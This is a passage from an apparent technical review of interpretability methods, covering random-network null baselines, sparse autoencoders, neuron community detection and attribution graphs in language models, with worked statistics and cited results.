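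With interchange ablation, removing the whole model did less damage on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks than removing only the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Comparing the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random edges may therefore reveal as much about the ablation method as about the circuit.

These tests are two years old, and all the circuits in them date from 2023 or earlier. Later work has dealt with some of their weaknesses. One is that researchers often test many candidate circuits and revise them along the way, which makes false positives more likely. If someone runs independent tests on 20 useless circuits at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides uncertainty estimates that stay valid when researchers check results as they come in and use them to choose the next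 experiment.

The random-circuit tests also rely on faithfulness scores, which can rank circuits wrongly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four search methods on 14 tasks with 30 random seeds each, producing 1,680 circuits. When it compared circuits of equal size from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes performed worse on new data. In one setting with zero ablation, it was worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points across these misranked pairs, though that figure doesn't show how common misranking is. A circuit can evidently beat every random subgraph on faithfulness and still perform worse than another circuit found by the same method.

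### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Out of 10,000 independent tests at the 5% level, about 500 will come out positive by chance.

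Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this episode. They call an explanation a dead salmon when a full analysis produces it for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In their own example, they gave 300 film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, and several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also did better than guessing. Other researchers have reported that saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered), sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can also produce plausible results on random networks.

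The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$ of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1} .$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 0.048, so the test needn't be expensive. Méloux and colleagues used 100 copies in each of three experiments with probes:

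- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were.
- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M, the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

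The trained BERT may still represent sentiment. But a probe can read much of the sentiment from the words themselves, and that information survives a pass through random layers. Training's contribution is the difference between the probe's results on the trained model and on the random copies, which a comparison with guessing can't isolate.

These experiments all concern probes and random weights. Méloux and colleagues list other nulls that could be used for circuits, including shuffled labels, partly trained models and networks with only one block randomised. Each suits a different claim; randomising one block, for example, tests whether that block's training matters.

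### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues regard comparison with random networks as a low bar. Their proposal to treat explanations as statistical estimates goes further. A researcher first declares a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations and a measure $D$ of error. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the smallest expected error,

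$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[ D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q) \big] .$$

For circuits, $\mathcal{E}$ contains the subgraphs, $D$ might be the KL divergence, and researchers usually ask what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If several members of $\mathcal{E}$ tie for the smallest error, researchers should report all of them.

One of their examples is essentially the two-edge network from the beginning, where either edge, $a$ or $b$, is enough by itself. Under the usual question, $a$ alone, $b$ alone and the pair all have zero error, so no chance baseline would distinguish between them.

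Asking what happens when someone sets $a$ to 1 on the corrupted prompt does separate them. The network's output turns on, but the circuit that contains only $b$ predicts that it stays off. The same question about $b$ rules out the circuit that contains only $a$, which leaves the pair as the unique answer. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways. The answer is also unique only relative to the declared questions, so two researchers who choose different questions can still get different circuits.

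### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random networks are a particular problem for circuits built from learned features, because the features may not reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one from before training, one with all weights redrawn at random, and one with everything redrawn except the embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding.

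Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per autoencoder by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to judge which tokens had activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models.

Random transformers may produce interpretable features because they preserve sparse structure already in their inputs. Suppose an activation is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has different directions but the same sparse $z$. If the embeddings already separate words such as "papers" and "trainers", an autoencoder can still find a feature for each after random layers. Heap and colleagues found features for these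 two words in an untrained Pythia. They suggest that random networks may preserve the sparsity of their inputs or increase it.

Heap and colleagues' result concerns the scores more than the features. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions. In random models, the well-described features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. They explicitly don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training.

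Other studies have found differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found earlier that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more from models trained on chess than from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. Its scores for trained and random versions were 0.801 and 0.608 in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.844 and 0.679 in Mistral 7B. The random versions yielded no coherent features. But the paper used only one random copy of each model, and by the formula above a single copy can't give a p-value below 0.5.

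Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead:

| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

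One of their baselines is only partly random, because it lets each feature direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, that is enough freedom for a feature direction to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any given direction, so the baseline can still learn a lot. The other baselines are stricter tests because they completely freeze either the directions or the activation patterns.

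The synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss because the true features are known. With 3,200 features, some much more common than others, three of four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another kind recovered only three of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the nodes of a feature circuit are the model's true features.

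A researcher can also test features one at a time. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives each feature a synthetic double, called a knockoff, that relates to the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to the task. A feature counts as a discovery if it is sufficiently more informative about the task than its double. The method selected 129 features with a false discovery rate of 10%, so at most about 13 should be false. That guarantee applies on average over repeated analyses, so this set could contain more. Like a probe, the method tests whether a feature is informative about the task, which doesn't prove that the model uses it.

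### The graph contract

*A Path Already Walked*, a position paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, asks researchers to settle such matters before they measure anything. *A Path Already Walked* draws on network neuroscience, which studies brains as graphs, and argues that a transformer doesn't come with a single graph. Researchers can construct many, so a claim about a model's graph needs a contract that declares:

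- the nodes, such as attention heads or learned features
- how effects become edges, including what happens to negative effects and weak ones
- the distribution of prompts
- the null model
- the behaviour that the graph should predict

The paper sketches one way to test a circuit against a chance baseline. The nodes are attention heads, and the edges are weighted by the size of patching effects on held-out prompts. The null model keeps the order of the layers and the density of edges between each pair of layers. The claim fails unless a graph statistic, such as how strongly the most connected heads are linked to one another, differs from its value under the null model and predicts the results of new patching experiments better than a simple count of components does.

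The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so nobody yet knows whether any of its eight proposed claims would hold up. A contract also leaves choices to the researcher, so two researchers could declare different thresholds and get different answers, as happened with the thousands of defensible analyses of IOI. The paper acknowledges this and recommends reporting how much the result depends on the threshold.

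### Feedforward loops in attribution graphs

Motif analysis shows how much the choice of null model can matter. A motif is a small pattern of edges that occurs more often in a graph than in randomised versions of it. Biologists have used motifs to study gene networks, and one can apply the same method to attribution graphs, which show how strongly learned features influence one another on a single prompt. The obvious motif to look for is the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B.

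We should expect feedforward loops in any layered graph. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes in a fixed order, and each pair has a 10% chance of an edge from the earlier node to the later one. About 162 trios will have all three edges, and every one is a feedforward loop, because a cycle would need an edge that runs backwards. If the null model gives each edge a random direction, a quarter of those trios become cycles, so it predicts about 121 feedforward loops and 40 cycles. Compared with this null model, the original graph has too many feedforward loops and no cycles, even though its edges were placed at random.

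A better null model allows only forward edges and keeps the number of edges into and out of each node, much as the null model for modularity keeps degrees, but it can still mislead. Suppose the 100 nodes belong to two token positions, 50 at each, and edges connect only nodes at the same position, with a 20% chance for each pair. The total number of edges is almost the same as before, but the graph now has about 314 feedforward loops. Rewiring it while keeping the order and the degrees mixes the two positions and leaves about 157. The original graph has twice as many loops as the null model predicts, even though the edges within each position are random. The excess comes only from features mostly influencing others at the same position, which is plausible in a transformer because MLP blocks work on each position separately.

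The null in the graph contract, which fixes the density between each pair of layers, wouldn't account for this either unless it also kept token positions separate. The residual stream is another complication because it gives every component a direct path to every later layer. If A affects B and B affects C, the architecture already provides a direct path from A to C, and the analyst's threshold determines whether it appears in the graph. To find out whether training makes these loops more common, a researcher could build attribution graphs in the same way for trained and untrained copies of the model and prune them to the same density. Patching could test whether the model relies on the loops, for instance by blocking the direct edge and the route through B separately and then together.

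## What community detection finds among a model's neurons

Researchers can also run community detection on a model's parts, where the lessons of network science apply directly. Unlike a circuit search, this doesn't require them to name a behaviour in advance, but they still have to decide what counts as an edge. Weights, correlations between activations, and causal effects each give a different graph of the same model.

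Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, split image classifiers into 12 groups of neurons with as little weight as possible between groups, then did the same to copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large classifiers were reliably easier to split than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, split layers of an image classifier in two and found only about 60% of the squared weight inside the groups, compared with 50% by chance. They call the groups "highly enmeshed". The two results are compatible, because a network can be easier to split than nearly every shuffled copy and still have heavily connected groups. In language models, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*,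 linked weight matrices that mattered for the same skills. The resulting communities had distinct mixes of skills, but fine-tuning only the matrices in one community gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random matrices.

### Linking neurons that matter together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly uses together. They chose neurons as their unit of analysis partly because Arora and colleagues had found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of learned features.

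They started with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt they scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

$$\text{score}(n) = \left| h_n \cdot \frac{\partial \log P(\hat{y})}{\partial h_n} \right| ,$$

where $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $\hat{y}$ is the token the model considers most likely. The score estimates how much the log-probability of $\hat{y}$ would change if the neuron were silent. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, so each prompt yields 150 neurons out of about 430,000. On addition prompts, the 40 neurons of layer 18 with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 that earlier research had tied to addition.

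Next, Shilov and colleagues counted how often each pair of neurons was on the list for the same prompt. Neurons that are often on the list will often coincide by chance, so the researchers converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what the two neurons' frequencies predict. For example, two neurons that are each on the list for 1,000 of the ten million prompts should coincide about 0.1 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If they coincide 100 times, the z-score is about 316. For two neurons that are each on the list for a million prompts, 100 coincidences more than expected would give a z-score of only about 0.3. The z-scores became the edge weights, and pairs with z-scores below 8 got no edge.

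They divided this graph using the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, with the Constant Potts Model, which avoids modularity's resolution limit by comparing every pair of nodes with a fixed value $\gamma$. The algorithm keeps a group only if the average z-score among its pairs is at least $\gamma$. They ran it with $\gamma$ at 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, pooled the results, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always-on" neurons from the communities because these appeared on the list for more than a fifth of all prompts.

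An edge in this graph means that two neurons tend to matter on the same prompts, not that one sends a signal to the other. A community therefore groups neurons without showing how they are connected. Shilov and colleagues expect that some communities are circuits with successive steps, while in others, neurons in several layers repeat the same simple contribution.

### Three causal tests

Neurons can matter on the same prompts without doing anything as a group, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They set neurons to zero at the last token, in some or all of the layers that contain the community, and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. A community passes on a prompt if one set of layers meets all three conditions:

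| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The sufficiency test is informative only if the layer is necessary for the prediction. If a layer hardly affects a prediction, removing the whole layer changes little, so any group of its neurons, even an empty one, would count as sufficient.

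A group of neurons fails the necessity test if the same layers contain a complete substitute for it, as they do for either of the two-neuron circuits in the XOR network described earlier. This is stricter than requiring sufficiency alone.

The tests are much less strict about where a community ends. If a group passes, the same group with a few idle neurons added will usually pass too, since keeping them does no harm and removing them makes no difference. So the tests can show that a group contains the neurons in those layers that the prediction depends on, but the exact list of members comes from the clustering.

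### Six neurons for "an"

The clearest example is a community that makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues studied six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. They chose 8,000 prompts ending in the article "an" without checking whether the community passed on them. This matters because a community will look good on prompts selected for its success.

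| Removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All MLP neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers are enough to keep the prediction almost unchanged on most prompts. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing the community also left some predictions intact, mostly in stock expressions such as "to give you an example", where other cues presumably lead the model to predict the word.

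Oddly, removing only the six neurons causes a larger median divergence than removing nearly every MLP neuron in those layers. This may be because other neurons in the same layers make words such as "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers (except the always-on ones) set to zero throughout:

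| Members of the community that remain | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

No single neuron is necessary, although the one in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A search that removed one neuron at a time would find nothing here, as in the two-edge network. Their method can find these neurons because it always keeps five per layer, however small their individual effects.

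The tests in the table also only loosely determine which neurons belong to the community. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 preserve the prediction about as well as all six, and removing those two and the one in layer 12 seriously damages it. These three neurons would therefore probably pass as a community on their own. The smallest sufficient group depends on the cut-off for sufficiency, and at 0.2 the pair in layers 5 and 12 is borderline.

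Some communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Other communities determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there" (nine neurons), add numbers (eight) or multiply them (42).

### How much the communities explain

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, some community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Many of the communities are very small. Counting only those with at most 16 neurons, the figure for at least one layer was 6.7%.

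Shilov and colleagues call such prompts "explained" in a narrow sense. The attention heads in every layer keep working, as do the MLP blocks outside the chosen layers. For a prompt with one explained layer, the community accounts for what one of the 32 MLP blocks contributes at the last token, while the rest of the model supplies that block's input and processes its output. The result is therefore not a full account of a tenth of the model's behaviour.

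The remaining 89.7% of prompts don't prove that most computation is spread over many neurons either. On some of them, removing the tested layers may change the prediction too little for any community to pass. The search can also miss groups that work across several token positions, such as when some neurons read the numbers in "2+5=" and others add them at the end. Some behaviours may be too rare for the search to link their neurons.

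Community detection finds common behaviours more easily, and many of the communities it finds do simple things. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function. About 42% complete stock phrases such as "each other", and 20% suppress a particular word that the model would otherwise overuse. 3.7% retrieve or compute something. Grammar accounts for 2.9% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that these communities explain, because rules such as using "an" before a vowel apply often.

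Part of the coverage doesn't depend on the clustering. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and layers. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. Some shuffled communities probably pass because they happen to contain one very influential neuron, like the one in the copying community. The shuffle is a good null model because the shuffled communities had as many opportunities to pass, in some set of layers on some prompt, as the real ones. The difference of seven percentage points therefore shows that it matters which neurons are grouped together.

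In the same experiment, Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they fired, without using gradients. Coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled communities. That comparison is a little unfair, since they shuffled only communities that had explained at least one prompt. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about graphs built from activations, because co-activation seems to be a poor guide to which neurons matter together.

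### Six resolutions at once

Shilov and colleagues say that no single value of $\gamma$ suits every mechanism, and their sweep of 14 values supports this. The best single value, 256, explained 5.74% of prompts. The best pair, 128 and 512, explained 8.13%, the six values they used explained 10.28%, and all 14 together explained 10.37%.

The choice of resolution affects which prompts are explained. Neither 128 nor 512 explains more than 5.74% of prompts by itself, and together they explain 8.13%, so they can have at most $2 \times 5.74 - 8.13 = 3.35\%$ of prompts in common. At least 58% of the prompts the pair explains are therefore explained at only one of the two resolutions. A researcher who had used only one resolution would have catalogued the model's behaviours rather differently.

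Choosing resolutions by causal tests, which network scientists can rarely do, is better than choosing them by how the partition looks. But adding resolutions never lowers coverage, so coverage can't be used to detect a resolution that produces bad communities.

Pooling would be easy to interpret if the communities were nested, with each small group inside a larger one. The Constant Potts Model doesn't guarantee this. Suppose four neurons form a chain, with z-scores of 600 between A and B, 700 between B and C, and 600 between C and D, and no other edges. Each grouping scores the sum of its internal z-scores minus $\gamma$ for every pair it puts together:

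| Grouping | Score at $\gamma = 256$ | Score at $\gamma = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 688 | 176 |
| B with C, the others alone | 444 | 188 |
| A, B and C together, D alone | 532 | −236 |
| All four together | 364 | −1,172 |

At 256 the best partition separates B from C, and at 512 it puts them together. The pooled list would contain all three pairs, which can't all be blocks of one hierarchy. Shilov and colleagues don't report how often this happens among their communities, or how often two different communities pass on the same prompt. They note that each partition assigns each neuron to only one group, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms. Pooling relaxes this constraint, so some conflicts between resolutions may reflect neurons that have two roles.

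The z-scores can also reintroduce a form of the resolution limit. In the earlier example, two neurons coincided on 100 of ten million prompts and had a z-score of about 316. Adding 30 million prompts on which neither neuron makes the list lowers the expected number of coincidences from 0.1 to 0.025 and doubles the z-score to about 632. At $\gamma = 512$, this change is enough to favor grouping the two neurons instead of separating them, although nothing about the neurons has changed. Modularity merges two cliques for much the same reason when the rest of the network grows. A value of $\gamma$ therefore has a fixed meaning only for a given collection of texts. Shilov and colleagues found that the communities were sensitive to the data as well as to the resolution.

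### Whether a second run would find the same groups

Leiden makes random choices, so if several partitions score almost equally well, different runs could produce different groups. Shilov and colleagues don't report repeating the clustering with other random seeds, or comparing the members of communities found in two separate samples of prompts. Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used to build the communities (10.21%) as on new ones (10.28%). This shows that the communities generalize to new text, but a different set might have generalized just as well.

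*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI circuit) built a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads from the weights alone, linking heads where one writes in directions that another reads. Louvain found five communities. In all ten runs with different seeds, one community contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Silencing that community's 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads from the same layers. Silencing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, so the community includes other heads that contribute to copying, which single-head tests had missed. But it may also include heads that contribute nothing to copying, because Louvain maximises modularity and could have merged a smaller group into this one.

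*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) divided Gemma 2 2B into parcels under 16 configurations, and the parcels' similarity depended on which setting varied. Changing only the number of clustering iterations gave nearly identical parcels, with an average similarity of 0.999. Across all 16 configurations, which also differed in choices such as how much of the data's variance to keep before clustering, the average was 0.786 and the lowest 0.642. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) ran Louvain 100 times on a graph of neurons and kept the partition with the highest modularity. This is a sensible way to get a high score, but it discards information about how much the partitions differed.

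A second run on an untrained model would show whether training created the communities. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared OLMo 3 7B before, during and after training. They built a graph linking coordinates of the residual stream whose values rose and fell together, then divided it into communities with Leiden and the Constant Potts Model. The untrained model also had communities, and in all 32 layers they captured more of how the layer transforms small changes in its input than random groups of the same sizes did. The architecture and random weights were therefore enough to produce this structure.

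Fernando and Guitchounts did find an effect of training. Many layers of the trained model amplified changes to coordinates linked to several communities more than changes to other coordinates. This effect was significant in none of the untrained model's layers, in 14 partway through training, and in 24 at the end. However, the final count depended heavily on the method of community detection. It was 24 with the Constant Potts Model, 12 and 8 with two versions of Leiden based on another score, and 4 with InfoMap, which follows random walks through the graph. Training produced the effect under all four methods, but the share of layers showing it ranged from an eighth to three quarters.

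## Whether circuits become less unique in larger models

Circuits seem less definite in larger models, though some of the apparent difference is due to chance. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search for a copying circuit with new words from the same frequency band, the average edge overlap was 0.795 in the smallest Pythia model and 0.385 in the largest. One might expect roughly this decline, because a bigger graph has far more subgraphs to choose from. But the circuits in the larger models also take up a smaller share of the graph, so they would overlap less by chance.

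### Correcting overlap for chance

Suppose two circuits each contain a share $p$ of a graph's edges, picked at random. An edge is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p} .$$

ACDC kept 30.9% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest, so the overlap expected by chance falls from 0.18 to 0.014. The observed overlap is about 4 times the chance level in the smallest model and about 27 times in the largest.

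| Model | Edges in the graph | Edges kept | Observed overlap | Chance overlap | Observed ÷ chance | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.183 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.066 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.022 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.048 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.014 | 27 | 0.38 |

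The last column, which corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, falls while the ratio rises. The ratio measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, and in the largest model ACDC clearly keeps returning to a small region of the graph. But the ratio's maximum differs between models. Two identical circuits would score 5.5 in the smallest model and 70 in the largest, so the smallest could never have reached a ratio of 27. The last column measures how close two searches come to returning the same circuit, and by that measure repeatability declines.

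It isn't clear that the number of parameters is the cause. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million one, so its graph is an eighth of the size, and its circuits overlap slightly more. The 160-million and 1-billion models have graphs of similar size, and the raw overlap falls from 0.589 in the smaller model to 0.478 in the larger, while its ratio to the overlap expected by chance hardly changes.

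The ratio also depends on the threshold, since moving the threshold one step changed circuit size by a factor of two or three. If the largest model's circuits had been twice as big and had overlapped just as much, the ratio would have been 13 instead of 27.

These figures only measure how repeatable one search method is, so correcting them for chance can't make them a test of uniqueness. In the two-edge network, ACDC was perfectly repeatable although the circuit wasn't unique. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found much less overlap when they penalised shared edges than when they only changed the random seed. Running their penalised search on models of several sizes would give better evidence of how scale affects uniqueness than repeating ACDC does.

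### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small enough, a researcher can test every subset of it. The engineer Ömer Tekin Yavuz did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starting from an example in Cammarata's essay on neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" at 91%. So the group matters, but the example doesn't show whether removing four of its neurons would have been enough to change the answer, or whether a different four would have worked as well.

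The 32-billion-parameter model didn't fit in the available GPU memory, so Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each. The main task used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the activations of the 12 neurons at the last token into the run on the full question, and checked whether the model now ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

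| Model | Questions tested | Answer flips with all 12 neurons | Two subsets with no shared neuron each flip it | Smallest subset that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely needed to flip one, and for 17 of the 28 questions whose answers flipped, either of two non-overlapping parts of the group was enough.

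Separate alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's logit minus the intermediate answer's. Separate alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 questions where this difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was above 4. A difference of 4 makes the right answer about 55 times as probable as the intermediate one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and calls the finding exploratory.

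Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5 when patched. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and the 12 contain two groups of five that don't overlap. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The neurons are equally interchangeable in both cases, but only the first has groups that don't overlap. The measured effects were close enough to additive to make this explanation a serious possibility, so a confident answer doesn't necessarily come from a more definite circuit.

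The largest model in the table has the fewest alternatives, but the experiment can't show whether size is the reason. The three models come from different families, with only one size per family for this task, and the Qwen questions had the largest leads.

The counts could be too low or too high. Yavuz looked for alternatives only among 12 preselected neurons and only at the last token, so there may be many more elsewhere. But Yavuz identified the separate subsets from logits, without checking what the model would write. In the Lion King example, the four small Qwen subsets that Yavuz did check all contained the same two neurons. Flipping an answer is also easier than producing it. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question removed 85% to 92% of the lead in the median case, so part of the effect is plain disruption, and a subset that pushes the model towards "Simba" isn't necessarily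 part of what finds "Scar".

The selected neurons were related to their own question. Their effects were almost the same when the question was rephrased, but on other questions the same neurons removed only 9% to 18% of the lead.

### Zero ablation and resampling disagree

In a second experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B pick a country's capital from two options, and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the lead by 24%. By the usual standards, this looks like a convincing set of neurons for recalling capitals.

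When Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, the lead didn't change. The neurons were nearly constant. A typical activation was about 2.5 and differed by only 0.12 from its average on other questions. The model depends on this signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries anything about Paris or Stockholm. It seems to be the kind of built-in offset that Wang and colleagues had in mind when they objected to zero ablation.

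The choice of ablation value also affects how one counts alternative circuits. Under zero ablation, eight of the ten questions had separate subsets that each produced at least half of the group's effect. A researcher might report these subsets as rival circuits for recalling capitals, when they are only different ways to remove part of a constant. But zero and replacement values sometimes have similar effects. For neurons that Yavuz selected by zero ablation on the two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B, replacing their values with those from another question did about as much damage as zeroing them.

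### Attribution graphs of a production model

Attribution graphs have extended circuit research to much larger models. Anthropic researchers developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which imitates a single MLP block, it has features that read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is

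$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Putting the features in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of fairly hard prompts.

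The researchers therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference at every layer and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run, so the outputs match the original's exactly. The influence of one feature on another is also linear, so an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. They then prune the graph, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes, which loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Finally, they sort the remaining features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

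Some results are hard to dismiss as artifacts. Lindsey and colleagues took a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku itself, and switched on "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, although their graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

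Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Nobody can interpret the error terms. On a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. Because the method copies the attention patterns, the graphs also don't show why the model attends where it does. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks B as correct, but not how the model identified B as correct.

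### How many graphs fit one prompt

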